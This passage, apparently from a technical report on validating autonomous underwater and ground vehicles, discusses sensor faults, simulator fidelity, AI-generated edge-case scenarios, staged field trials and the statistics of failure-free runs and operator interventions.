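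Random measurement errors are easier to handle. If distance readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and follow a normal distribution, adding 0.3 metres to the trigger distance covers all but about one reading in 740, and the next reading will probably be better. But if the sonar freezes and keeps reporting six metres, the extra 0.3 metres will not help. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies mobile-phone networks, finds that existing guarantees for this kind of architecture assume the monitor's measurement errors are either zero or random. That assumption fails when an attacker controls the readings or a sensor freezes.

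Wei and colleagues list failure rates for the power supply of the AUV's proximity sensor. The safety-related parts have a combined rate of 129 failures per billion hours, and 8.5 of those would violate a safety goal without being caught. About 93 percent of the failures are therefore harmless or caught, which meets the 90 percent target. However, ordinary hardware analysis like this does not cover cases where a working sonar receives no echo from a silted pipe, because no part has failed.

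A monitor can at least check that sensor readings arrive on time and change as the vehicle moves, and raise an alarm if they stop. A second sensor helps more if it works on a different principle and has its own power supply, although silt may still keep both a camera and a sonar from working on the same stretch of pipe.

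## What simulated trials can show

A classifier and a monitor that both fail on silted pipe may still pass months of sea trials, because silted pipe can be rare and nobody wants to risk a collision with a working pipeline. In a simulator, engineers can cover the pipe with silt as often as they like, jam a fin during the approach, and repeat the run with only the water current changed. But the results support a claim about the real vehicle only if the simulator reproduces whatever determines whether that vehicle succeeds or fails.

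### The parts of a simulator

A simulator repeats a short cycle many times a second. It calculates the forces on the vehicle, moves it, works out what each sensor would measure from the new position, passes the measurements to the vehicle's software, and applies the commands that come back. *Underwater Robotic Simulators Review for Autonomous System Development* (Aldhaheri, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares five open-source simulators and describes the structure they share. A physics engine handles motion and collisions, a graphics engine draws the scene, and add-on modules imitate particular sensors and thrusters.

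The physics engine often comes from a video game. HoloOcean, one of the five simulators, at first relied on the general-purpose physics of the game engine it runs on. Meyers and Mangelson (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean*, gave it the standard equation of motion for underwater vehicles and a formula for the force on each fin of a torpedo-shaped AUV:

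$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 A\, C_L\, \delta.$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the water, $v$ the speed of the water past the fin, $A$ the fin's area, $C_L$ its lift coefficient and $\delta$ its angle. Because lift grows with the square of the speed, a simulator that overstates the AUV's speed by 10 percent also overstates the lift from its fins by 21 percent.

The environment model contains the terrain or seabed, the objects on it, and conditions such as rain, currents and the clarity of the water. The sensor models then add noise, and the type of noise matters as much as its size. If each depth reading has an independent error, averaging 100 readings makes the error ten times smaller. Real errors often drift, and Aldhaheri and colleagues recommend a model in which each error depends on the one before. In its simplest form,

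$$n_{k+1} = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}\, n_k + w_k,$$

where $n_k$ is the current error, $\Delta t$ the time between readings, $w_k$ a fresh random disturbance, and $\tau$ the time over which old errors fade. If $\tau$ is 100 seconds, averaging ten seconds of readings hardly helps. A simulator with only independent noise would therefore make the AUV's navigation look better than it is.

Faults occur in a simulator only if someone has programmed them. Ruchkin and colleagues could study a stuck fin because they had built that fault into their runs. Simulated trials can't show how a vehicle would respond to a fault that nobody thought to include, such as a loose connector.

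The last part is the vehicle's own software, which engineers can run on an ordinary computer connected to the simulator (software in the loop) or on the vehicle's hardware (hardware in the loop). Meyers and Mangelson did both with CougUV, an AUV from their laboratory at Brigham Young University. In the hardware test, the simulator sent depth readings ten times a second in the format of the real sensor. The AUV's computer chose the fin angles, the real fins moved, and the simulator calculated the resulting motion. This tests the code that will go to sea and can reveal, for example, that a program is too slow for its sensors. It leaves out the real sensors and their drivers, and the fins move in air, so their motors don't have to push against water.

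Some simulated trials model much less of the vehicle. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), the planner of a simulated UGV received the vehicle's position and motion directly from the simulator. When the UGV hit an obstacle, the simulator recorded the collision and the UGV drove on unaffected. This setup is adequate for comparing planners, but it cannot show what happens when perception fails or how severe a collision would be.

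### Comparisons with tanks, lakes and rough ground

In 2025, Meyers and Mangelson compared CougUV's depth and heading control in simulation with field trials, and found that heading settings tuned in the simulator worked fairly well on the real AUV. They took the simulator's parameters from drawings, data sheets and calculations, so this was a genuine prediction. However, the simulated water had no currents or waves and the real water had few, so the match doesn't show how well the simulator would predict performance in rougher conditions.

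According to *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (2026), widely used underwater simulators often lack realistic inertial and Doppler velocity sensors, magnetic disturbances and contact with the seabed, even where their images look convincing. An AUV tested in such a simulator may estimate its position much more accurately than it would at sea.

*OceanSim* (2025) describes a simulator of underwater cameras and sonar, which its developers compared with recordings of a rock platform in a towing tank. They measured the colour error of the camera images only after adjusting the simulated water by hand until the images looked right. They compared the sonar images by eye. *Towards Realistic 3D Sonar Simulation* (2026) rates OceanSim highly for two-dimensional imaging sonar but notes that it does not fully calculate how sound travels through water, which matters for echoes that arrive indirectly.

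*Physics-informed simulation framework for realistic sonar image generation and statistical validation* notes that synthetic sonar images are rarely compared quantitatively with real ones. Developers more often train a network on a mixture of the two and check whether it improves, which can hide differences between them. The framework instead compares the statistics of the images directly.

For off-road driving, *YOPO-Rally* (2025) notes that the best-known driving simulators, CARLA and AirSim, are designed for cities. It adds that simulated colour images differ most from real ones, depth images less, and lidar least. Even simulated lidar can be wrong in vegetation, because game engines usually treat the laser beam as a thin line that hits either a leaf or the rock behind it. A real beam widens as it travels, so part of it may hit the leaf and the rest the rock.

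Soil is even harder to simulate. The tyre model in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* matches measurements on fine, dry soil at one test site in Michigan, but it may not be accurate on mud.

The same simulated trials can accurately predict one measure of field performance but not another. *Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain* (2025) compares three settings of a planner, using about 1,500 simulated samples and ten field samples for each.

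| Ratio of medians | Simulation | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Planning time, A to B | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Planning time, C to B | 4.44 | 5.46 |
| Extra distance driven, A to B | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Extra distance driven, C to B | 3.55 | 1.76 |

The simulator ranked the settings correctly every time, which is enough for a developer to choose between them. But it predicted that setting C would cause 3.55 times as much extra driving as setting B, twice the ratio measured in the field. The real vehicle completed all 30 runs, so the trials could not test whether the simulator predicts failures.

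### Choosing the situations

If engineers draw situations at random from the operational profile, the share of failed runs estimates the failure rate of the simulated vehicle. After 10,000 runs without a failure, they could be 95 percent confident that this rate is below 0.03 percent. But random draws seldom include rare dangers. Li (2023) argues in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* that even an enormous simulated mileage is insufficient without evidence that it covers most of the relevant situations.

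One way to cover an operating domain systematically is to divide it into a grid of situations. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) does this, adds data on how the vehicle behaves in those situations, and uses a model checker to calculate how likely the vehicle is to meet each safety requirement. A grid can also show the conditions in which a vehicle should not operate. *A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation* (2025) varied the time of day, the weather and the software components of a simulated off-road vehicle. No evening or night run met all the requirements, so the paper suggests limiting the vehicle to mornings and afternoons.

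The vehicle did about equally well in all weather conditions but was slightly less reliable in snow. This could mean that it handles weather well or that the simulated weather was too mild. Zhao and colleagues found that networks combining camera and lidar did badly in snow when tested on real images, so the second explanation is worth checking.

A third approach is to search for failures, using the result of each run to choose the next situation. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) applies this to industrial robots. Search can find faults that random runs would take years to find, but the share of its runs that fail does not show how often the vehicle would fail in use. Suppose that one pipeline approach in 10,000 involves a cross-current at a silted bend, and that the AUV fails on half of these. This situation then causes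 one failure in 20,000 approaches. A search that finds it might spend 900 of 1,000 runs on it and record 450 failures, or 45 percent.

Engineers can correct the figure if they know how likely the search was to choose each situation. They weight each failure by $Op(x)/q(x)$, where $Op(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in use and $q(x)$ is its probability in the search. At the bend this weight is 0.0001/0.9, or 1/9,000, so the 450 failures count as 0.05 of a failure in 1,000 runs, which again gives one in 20,000. Many search methods adapt as they go and provide no usable $q(x)$, so their results cannot be corrected this way. Some failures these methods find may not belong in the sum, since *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) warns that the situations they generate may never happen in the real world.

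Search is still often better for finding faults. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares testing on selected high-risk scenarios with accumulating miles and finds that neither is always better.

### Edge cases written by AI agents

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used language models to direct the search. They tested a simulated robot that had learned to navigate by reinforcement learning. It had to visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room in the right order, using a seven-beam lidar to avoid obstacles.

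One language model writes a layout of tiles and obstacles as a list of coordinates, and a different model critiques it. The first model revises the layout, and the simulator runs the robot through it 50 times. The program then prompts for similar layouts if the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, has more than 24 collisions in total, or visits less than 75 percent of the tiles on average. Otherwise it prompts for a layout unlike the recent ones. The whole system runs on one laptop, so a small company could use it without sending safety data elsewhere.

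The team compared 512 of the agents' layouts with two sets of 512 random ones, with 25,600 runs per set. The robot succeeded in 82.0 percent of runs on random layouts with one to ten obstacles and 79.6 percent on those with five to ten. It succeeded less often on the agents' layouts and hit more obstacles. The worst layout had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. In 50 runs on that layout, the robot had 89 collisions, ran out of time 15 times and ended at a wrong tile seven times. Engineers can use such a result, for example, by training the robot on similar clusters.

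It is less clear whether the language models were responsible for these results. Their layouts usually had the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles. A random generator fixed at those numbers would also have produced crowded rooms, so the comparison needs one as a baseline. Some layouts exceeded the ten-obstacle limit, so failures on them fall outside the stated domain. Two of the three worst layouts were versions of the same design, which is another reason not to estimate a failure rate from these results.

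Hodge and colleagues recommend using the agents to supplement random testing, because the agents covered the room less evenly than random testing did. They found that runs on the agents' layouts generally ended with higher rewards, despite the extra failures, and suspect that some revisions made hard layouts easy. All the obstacles were static, and the team has not yet tested the layouts on a physical robot.

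### Statistical verification of a full-scale UGV

Israel's RobIL programme brought universities and companies together to develop an off-road UGV. *RobIL* (2017) explains that existing safety engineering did not fully cover algorithms based on AI and machine learning, and proposes statistical testing in simulation for them. In *Functional Safety Verification for Autonomous UGVs*, Meltz and Guterman (2019) developed the method and used it to verify safe autonomous off-road navigation in a full-scale vehicle. They concluded that statistics on the function's performance in simulated scenarios could accurately predict the vehicle's overall safety in real life.

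For an assessor, the value of agreement between simulated and physical trials depends on how many physical runs there were and how often the vehicle failed in them. Suppose a simulator predicts failure in 2 percent of runs and the real vehicle completes 50 runs without failing. The results are compatible with that prediction, but they would also be compatible with a prediction of 0.1 percent or 5 percent.

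### Rain, dust and soft ground

The US Army and Mississippi State University studied obstacle avoidance in a three-phase project, described most fully in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*, by Carruth, Goodin and colleagues. The team used MAVS, the university's own simulator, which models rain, dust, soft soil and the widening of laser beams. *Simulation-based Testing of Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Goodin, Carruth and colleagues, 2022) notes that failures of unmanned ground vehicles are infrequent and hard to diagnose. A simulator helps with diagnosis because the true position of everything in it is known.

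| Phase | Runs | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 3,000 simulated | Rain, dust, sensor errors, three perception methods |
| Planning | 32,400 simulated | Three planners, six speeds, nine box widths, two surfaces |
| Validation | 200 physical on gravel, 54 physical on soft soil, and matching simulations | Speed and surface |

In the perception phase, the UGV approached a barrier one metre high and two metres wide at 10 metres per second and had to drive round it. It failed in 6.5 percent of runs overall and in fewer than 1 percent under ideal conditions. Rain affected stereo cameras far more than lidar. With lidar, a written rule that marks steep changes in height as obstacles did better than a neural network. The network was trained on point clouds that MAVS itself generated, so a gap between simulated and real data cannot explain why it did worse.

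The team also measured the errors at each step, from the lidar points to the obstacle map and the path. These errors were poor predictors of whether the vehicle would fail, so a good score for one component is weak evidence that the vehicle will avoid an obstacle.

In the planning phase, two of the three planners surprisingly crashed more often at low speeds. The box stood exactly in the middle of the lane, so left and right were equally good, and these planners sometimes delayed choosing a side until it was too late. The third planner had a penalty for changing sides and usually chose earlier. The fault is worth fixing, but the crash rate would not carry over to ordinary use because real obstacles are seldom placed so symmetrically.

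In the validation phase, the team installed the software on a Polaris MRZR-D4, a light off-road vehicle, and drove it towards a cardboard box between two fences. An operator stopped the vehicle if it was about to hit the box or leave the road.

| Speed on gravel | Real failures in 50 runs | Simulated failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1 | 0 |
| 7 m/s | 4 | 0 |
| 9 m/s | 2 | 0 |
| 11 m/s | 5 | 0 |

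According to the paper's conclusion, the failure rates matched within 90 percent confidence intervals, but according to its detailed results, the simulator under-predicted failures at 11 metres per second. The detailed results are more convincing because, with 50 simulated runs at each speed and equal underlying failure rates, all 12 failures would occur in the real trials only about once in 5,000 such comparisons.

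Carruth and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the localisation system, which sometimes calculated the wrong heading at start-up and sent the vehicle off the road. MAVS did not include this fault. But at least four failures were collisions or stops just before a collision, and the simulator predicted none of those either. The paper reports five failures at 11 metres per second but gives the type of only three.

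Simulated paths had the right general shape, but the real vehicle swerved further to the left. At 5 metres per second, it passed the box on the left in 48 of 50 runs. The team suspected that the vehicle's satellite receivers were slightly misaligned. When they added the misalignment to the simulator, the simulated vehicle also passed on the left in 48 of 50 runs. This supports the diagnosis, but the team already knew the result they were trying to reproduce, so the match was not a prediction. Average speeds on gravel also matched very well, after the team had adjusted the simulated throttle to agree with the physical trials.

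On soft soil, the simulator overestimated the vehicle's speed. The real tests took place in a recently tilled rice field, whereas the soil model described undisturbed ground. The real vehicle cut ruts 8 to 15 centimetres deep, could not easily steer out of them, and picked up as much as 45 kilograms of mud. Neither the real nor the simulated vehicle failed. The team completed 50 runs at 5 metres per second but only four at higher speeds before the field dried out.

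The physical trials provide little support for the results on rain and dust because the team could not reproduce those conditions outdoors. The team had also moved the lidar from the roof to the front of the vehicle, lowering it from about 1.8 to 0.75 metres, and had replaced the physics engine used in the perception phase.

### NATO's common scenario

Studies like these are hard to compare because each has its own course and measures. A NATO research group with 70 members from 19 nations has developed a shared scenario, which Jayakumar describes in *Off-Road Mobility Assessment Methods and Tools for Autonomous Military Ground Systems*. Two crewed and two uncrewed vehicles leave a base, scout a route and return. The mission has 35 segments, including a ditch, tall grass, a soft-soil pit and a deer crossing.

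The group's lidar model includes false objects caused by reflections and distortion caused by the vehicle moving during a scan. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second moves one metre during each turn of a lidar that turns ten times a second. The group also defined 220 measures of performance, several of which compare the simulated vehicle's position, speed, roll and pitch with those of the real one in a physical test.

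Assessors list uncertain inputs, such as soil moisture, dust and tyre pressure, and estimate how much each varies. They run the scenario across those ranges and compare the spread of results with the spread in physical data. When Jayakumar presented the work, the virtual demonstration was still in progress and a demonstration with vehicles was only a possibility. The group has therefore supplied a method but not yet evidence that simulation predicts how these vehicles behave.

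### When a simulator is credible

A vehicle can pass a simulated trial because it is good, because the simulator is too lenient or because the scenarios are too easy. *A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing* (2021) accordingly treats the quality of the vehicle, of the simulation models and of the scenarios as separate matters. An assessor who wants to rule out a lenient simulator should ask for four things:

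- A stated purpose. MAVS reproduced the general shape of paths on gravel but not the failure rate, so it could be credible for one claim and not the other.
- Physical data from the same conditions. Trials on gravel cannot validate a model of tilled soil.
- A known error. If the simulator has overstated an AUV's distance from a pipe by up to 0.4 metres, a vehicle that must stay two metres away should keep at least 2.4 metres in simulation.
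- Version control. The team should record which versions of the simulator, the vehicle's software and the scenarios produced each result, and repeat the validation after a change that could affect it.

If a simulator has merely been adjusted until it matches physical data, its validation covers only the conditions already tried. Engineers hardly need it for those conditions, because they already have the data, and they cannot trust it for others. They have more reason to trust a simulator in untried conditions when its parts rest on physics that they can test separately. For example, nobody drove the MRZR-D4 through a measured dust cloud, but the dust model in MAVS uses laboratory measurements of how dust affects lidar. Simulation can also fill in between tested conditions, such as the speeds between 5 and 11 metres per second.

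Testing the parts of a simulator separately does not show how they interact. The ruts in the rice field changed both the soil's resistance and the steering, but the soil model was designed for undisturbed ground and included neither effect. A better check is to predict the result of a trial in new conditions before running it, and to adjust the simulator only after comparing the prediction with the result. In the rice field, this check would have shown that MAVS was not yet fit for predicting speed on tilled soil.

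The objection also matters less when engineers use simulation only to find faults. Even if the simulator is crude, a simulated crash can give them a useful reason to check the software or repeat the situation with the real vehicle. But a claim based on a simulated run without a crash depends entirely on the simulator being right.

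## Physical trials and how much they prove

A physical trial tests a vehicle with its real sensors in real water or on real soil, so the results don't depend on a simulator being right. But a real vehicle can injure someone, and a team that could simulate 10,000 runs overnight may manage only a few dozen outdoors. Engineers therefore lift the restrictions on a vehicle in stages, and they need to know how much a few dozen successful runs can prove.

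### From the bench to wider use

| Stage | What engineers control | What they measure | What stops the trial | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | Commands, power, signal strength | Response to commands, reported and true state | Emergency stop | Emergency stop works; response to a lost link is known |
| Tank or closed course | Layout, speed, obstacles, faults | Detection, response, clearance | Emergency stop, or leaving the work area | Right response in the planned scenarios |
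| Supervised trial in open water or rough country | Route, timing and crew | Distance, takeovers, faults | Operator takeover or recall | Failure rate below an agreed limit |
| Wider use | Operating domain | Hours, incidents, near misses | Fallback, or withdrawal of the fleet | New evidence before a wider domain or new software |

The U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center's *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010) describes the first stage in detail. If a UGV could injure someone, testers must fit an independent emergency stop and check it before they do anything else. They send the first driving commands with the vehicle on jacks so that its wheels or tracks can turn without moving it. Then they restrain or confine it, start a slow, wide turn, and try each emergency stop. People stay far enough away to be safe if the vehicle moves at full throttle without a command.

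To test the radio link, testers connect the vehicle to its control unit by cable and weaken the signal in steps until contact fails. They then watch the vehicle for at least three minutes in case it does something undocumented. They also compare the speed, gear and brake settings that the vehicle reports with independent measurements, because someone may walk up to a vehicle that wrongly reports its brakes as on.

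For the second stage, the Test Center's *Creation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Scenarios* (2020) starts with a straight run in clear weather and daylight, on a dry road without obstacles. Later runs vary these conditions. Even without obstacles, five speed bands, four kinds of weather, five light levels and two road surfaces make 200 combinations. Testers therefore use design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing a small set of combinations that still separates the effects of the conditions.

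For each obstacle, testers use the vehicle's own data to record whether it observed the obstacle, recognised it and responded correctly. A UGV that mistakes a child for a bush and stops has responded correctly, but if its developers later teach it to push through bushes, it might drive over a child it mistakes for one. Testers also force failures, such as a camera losing power or a flat tyre, and time the response. The procedure has no pass mark, so the test officer decides whether to move on.

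Neither Army procedure covers a UGV that drives itself off-road. The 2010 procedure is for remotely controlled vehicles and explicitly excludes autonomous ones, while the 2020 procedure is for roads, streets and car parks.

AUV teams work through similar stages. The British Autosub team tested its first vehicle in Portland Harbour for three days in July 1996. According to the National Oceanography Centre, the first run lasted five minutes at a depth of three metres, which the vehicle held to within half a metre. The team first tried autonomous mode on the tenth mission. *Autosub6000* (McPhail, Furlong and colleagues, 2008) reports that the later vehicle of that name completed its first deep-water engineering trials in September 2007 and began scientific work less than a year later.

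Engineers can still create a fault on purpose in a supervised trial. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes an open-water trial of an underwater vehicle whose route came from a language model on shore. Before launch, the team removed the lower rudder to create the fault and checked the wireless link at both ends. The vehicle's software had to detect the fault and request a new plan, and a separate program checked that plan against three constraints before the vehicle acted on it. Shore equipment logged position, heading, speed and depth ten times a second, so the team would have had a record even if the vehicle had sunk.

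A physical trial of a full-size vehicle on rough terrain may test only part of the chain from sensor to actuator. In the trials in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, software steered a Polaris MRZR-D4 with a safety driver on board. The software had a map of the terrain and obstacles in advance, and its only sensor was a satellite and inertial positioning unit. The trials can therefore support claims about planning and control, but not about perception.

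### Demonstrations and tests

A demonstration shows that a vehicle can do something at least once, whereas a test has a criterion, set in advance, that the vehicle can fail. *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots* (2025) reports a test of a finned robot in an Estonian swimming pool 1.65 metres deep. With some of its fins disabled, the robot had to reach the surface within 60 seconds, and it failed if it left the work area for more than five seconds. A learned controller succeeded in 24 of 28 trials, and the baseline in 8 of 14.

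ARRNet's *UGV* (2025), a procedure from the UK's Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network, also has a clear criterion. A UGV drives along a ten-metre crop plot at 0.2 metres per second, three times in each direction. Each of the six runs must produce at least 50 images, and at least 90 percent of them must pass an automatic check of sharpness and exposure. The test measures only image quality, so a UGV could pass it and still fail to stop for a farm worker.

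The largest recent off-road trials were part of RACER, a DARPA programme that began in 2021 and was nearly finished in January 2026. DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020) put the average speed of earlier self-driving vehicles on complex terrain at no more than 2.5 metres per second, or 5.6 miles per hour. The table gives the results of two RACER experiments, as reported in DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) and *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024).

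| | Experiment 3, California, March 2023 | Experiment 4, Texas, late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | More than 55 | More than 30 |
| Length of each run | About 4 to 11 miles | 3 to 10 miles |
| Total distance | 246 miles in 24.6 hours | More than 150 miles |
| Top speed | About 25 mph | 30 mph |
| People on board | None; safety operator in a chase vehicle | None |
| Interventions | Not given | Not given |

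The average speed in California was 10 miles per hour, nearly twice the earlier figure. The Texas experiment was the harder test of learned perception because the teams had never seen the terrain or any data from it and had no practice runs. In AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*, the programme manager, Stuart Young, says DARPA always withholds data from the test courses. He also mentions encountering barbed-wire fences, for which the perception software had no class.

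For RACER's first phase, DARPA wanted an average speed of 18 kilometres per hour and no more than one intervention every two kilometres. That limit would have allowed 198 interventions over the 246 miles (396 kilometres) in California. Young said the teams had reduced their interaction with the vehicles, but without a count of interventions, nobody outside the programme can tell whether they met the limit.

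The RACER programme's last events were closer to demonstrations than tests. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) reports that in October 2025, Army engineers paired a RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched charge that clears a path through a minefield. In November, soldiers sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during an exercise. A sergeant praised the system, but the article gives no criterion for success or count of failures. The events are good evidence that soldiers can use the vehicles, but they provide little evidence of how often the vehicles fail.

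The Army's pilot of self-driving cars and vans on its bases is at an earlier stage. Nieberg reports that five company teams are competing for up to $30 million and that vehicles arrived at Fort Benning on 4 November 2026. The first few weeks were for mapping, and self-driving tests were to follow until the end of the year, so there were no safety results yet. Nieberg does not mention a distance the vehicles must drive, or a maximum number of takeovers, before the safety drivers leave. Without such limits, it is hard to say what would count as failing.

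### What a run of successes proves

Suppose that each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If this chance is 5 percent or less, a vehicle with a failure rate of $p$ or worse would rarely do so well, and engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below $p$. The number of trials they need is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

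| Claim: failure rate below | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In the invented pipeline example, the classifier was allowed to mislabel the pipe on at most 0.4 percent of approaches. Showing that it met this limit would take 748 approaches without an error. The limit for the whole vehicle was one unsafe mission in 1,000. An operator that runs 500 missions a year would need six years without an unsafe mission to show that the vehicle met it.

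A single failure raises the requirement for the 1 percent claim from 299 trials to 473, because the engineers must now make the combined chance of no failure and one failure small:

$$(1-p)^n + np\,(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05.$$

Testers have to choose before they start between 299 trials with no failures and 473 trials with at most one. If they plan 299, see a failure, and then extend the series to 473, a vehicle with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 7.6 percent chance of passing rather than 5 percent. Planning for 473 from the start is often wiser, because good vehicles sometimes fail too. A vehicle that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 74 percent chance of completing 299 without a failure, but a 92 percent chance of completing 473 with at most one.

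The AUV Ran had completed more than 40 missions under ice before it was lost, but that record should have given little comfort. Under the formula, 40 missions without a loss show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the risk of loss is below about 7 percent per mission.

Published fleet records are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. *The extra-large AUV*, from the Royal Institution of Naval Architects, reports that Anduril's Dive-XL completed a continuous voyage of 100 hours in 2024. If the failure rate per hour is constant, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about three failures per 100 hours, because a vehicle with that rate would finish such a voyage one time in 20. Drastic News' *REMUS 100 completes 935 missions with two days of downtime* describes a small AUV with a much longer record. If none of the 935 missions had included a collision, the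 same method would put the collision rate below about 0.3 percent per mission. But the low downtime doesn't show that there were no collisions, because an AUV can hit a pipe without needing repairs.

For UGVs, distance may be a better unit than runs. Even if all 246 miles of RACER's California experiment had been collision-free, they would support only a claim of less than one collision per 82 miles.

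### When the formula misleads

These bounds assume that the trials are independent. In the Estonian pool, both controllers failed on the same combinations of disabled fins. Repeating a combination that the controller can handle adds successes but gives no information about those it can't. The score of 24 out of 28 therefore depends heavily on which combinations the team chose and how often it repeated them.

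If trial outcomes may be correlated, a long run without failures can eventually weaken a reliability claim, as Salako and Muhammad found for road vehicles. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a failure can help support such a claim. If the vehicle fails once and then succeeds many times, its failures probably do not come in clusters, since more would otherwise have followed the first. The assessor's confidence can then keep growing towards certainty.

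The trials must also resemble the vehicle's actual use. Griffiths and Trembanis, in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, point out that the chance of losing an AUV depends on its fault history, where it operates, and how the two interact. A thruster failure that is a nuisance in open water may cause the loss of an AUV under an ice shelf, so a thousand successful missions in open water would prove little about missions under ice. Even at a single site, if the crew stays ashore in rough weather, the trials provide evidence only about calm conditions.

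Observers also have to notice every failure. If they miss one in five, the 1 percent claim needs 373 trials without a recorded failure instead of 299. Perception errors are the easiest to miss, because a UGV that fails to see a rock may happen to drive past it. In the Jackal study, nobody counted misread signs. The Army's 2020 procedure helps by requiring video of the whole test and, where applicable, an accurate digital model of the course, which testers can compare with what the vehicle perceived.

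### What retraining does to earlier trials

The bound applies to one version of the software. The U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center tells testers to record the versions of all software and hardware and keep them unchanged, and testers may have to repeat scenarios after a revision. With hand-written code, an engineer can often show that a change to the battery display does not affect the steering, but retraining a network can change its output for any input, including inputs it previously handled correctly.

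*FLINT* (2026) shows how a small change can affect a vehicle. The researchers drove a Clearpath Husky along the same route four times in one day with the same planner, changing only the part of the network that turns image features into a terrain rating. That part has fewer than 200,000 parameters, about 1 percent as many as the rest of the network, and its four versions were trained on different labels. The table also gives each version's IoU on RELLIS-3D images.

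| Training labels | IoU on images | Distance driven | Share of driving autonomous | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 0.824 | 1,115 m | 96.3% | 7 |
| Driven path, extended to whole surfaces | 0.749 | 1,126 m | 99.0% | 3 |
| Driven path, extended to similar-looking areas | 0.418 | 1,060 m | 97.7% | 3 |
| Driven path only | 0.366 | 1,165 m | 87.5% | 8 |

The version with the best score on images needed more than twice as many interventions as two versions with lower scores. A team that retrains a network and repeats only the image test could therefore miss a decline in performance. But the counts are small. If two versions were equally good, chance would split the interventions at least as unevenly as 3 to 8 more than one time in five.

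Frequent retraining can keep a team from ever testing one version enough to support a strong safety claim. If a team runs 100 trials a month and retrains every month, it can at best show that each version's failure rate is below about 3 percent, however many years the programme lasts. DARPA reports that RACER cut retraining time from weeks to a day, which helps soldiers moving to unfamiliar terrain but leaves little time to test the new version. DARPA also allowed the teams to improve their software on site during the Texas experiment, so the 150 miles may include driving by several versions.

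Engineers can keep some of the earlier evidence by replaying recorded sensor data through the new network. Suppose the old version completed 299 trials without a failure, and the new version makes no dangerous error on recordings of all 299. Any failure of the new version is either one the old version would also have had or one that retraining introduced. The probability of each kind is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, so the new version's total probability of failure is below 2 percent with at least 90 percent confidence. This works only if the team has kept the recordings out of the training data. It also works better for a detector than for a controller, because a new controller would have steered the vehicle somewhere else, and the recording does not show what the sensors would have detected there.

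### Counting operator interventions

Physical trials can't show how often the most important failures would occur without supervision, because human supervisors step in to prevent them. *TreeIRL* (2025), which tests a road car, notes that such trials will always record zero collisions because the safety driver takes over first. It therefore counts takeovers, sorts them by cause, and reports the miles driven per event. Off-road trials include some collisions, but their operators also prevent many, so the main result is usually the number of interventions.

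Teams define an intervention in different ways:

- *FLINT* counts every time the operator switches off autonomous mode, for any reason.
- Triest and colleagues told their operator to step in only if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress.
- *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) also counts a vehicle that commits to a route from which it could reach the goal only by doubling back.

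If a UGV turned into a long dead end, the operator would intervene at once under the last rule, but might not intervene until it stopped under the second. Comparisons within one study are more meaningful, such as the 85 percent reduction that Viswanath and colleagues measured. Even then, a nervous operator steps in more often than a relaxed one.

The reason for each intervention matters more to a safety claim than the total number of interventions. *FLINT* separates minor interventions, where the terrain rating was right but the planner could not manage a sharp turn, from major ones, where the network had misjudged the terrain. The researchers made this distinction afterwards from video and recorded maps, but their published totals combine both kinds.

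Suppose a UGV drives 500 kilometres with ten interventions, and a review finds that two of them prevented a collision. With 95 percent confidence, the UGV would collide less often than once every 79 kilometres without an operator. If the reviewers can't rule out a collision in any of the ten cases, that distance falls to 29 kilometres. A cautious team would write the rule for intervening before the trial, log the vehicle's planned path at each takeover, and count doubtful cases as failures. It would also have people who did not build the vehicle do the review.

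### Rare and severe events

Trials of road vehicles fall far short of the distance needed to prove that deaths will be rare. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses a target from the research organisation RAND of 8.72 deaths per billion miles, 20 percent below the rate for human drivers in 2013. By the formula, a fleet would have to drive 344 million miles without a death to support the claim that it meets this target. That is about 1.4 million times the distance of RACER's California experiment. If deaths did occur at the target rate, RAND calculated that the fleet would need to drive about five billion miles, and some 43 people would die in the process. UGV and AUV fleets are much smaller, and their developers change the software long before any vehicle has covered such distances.

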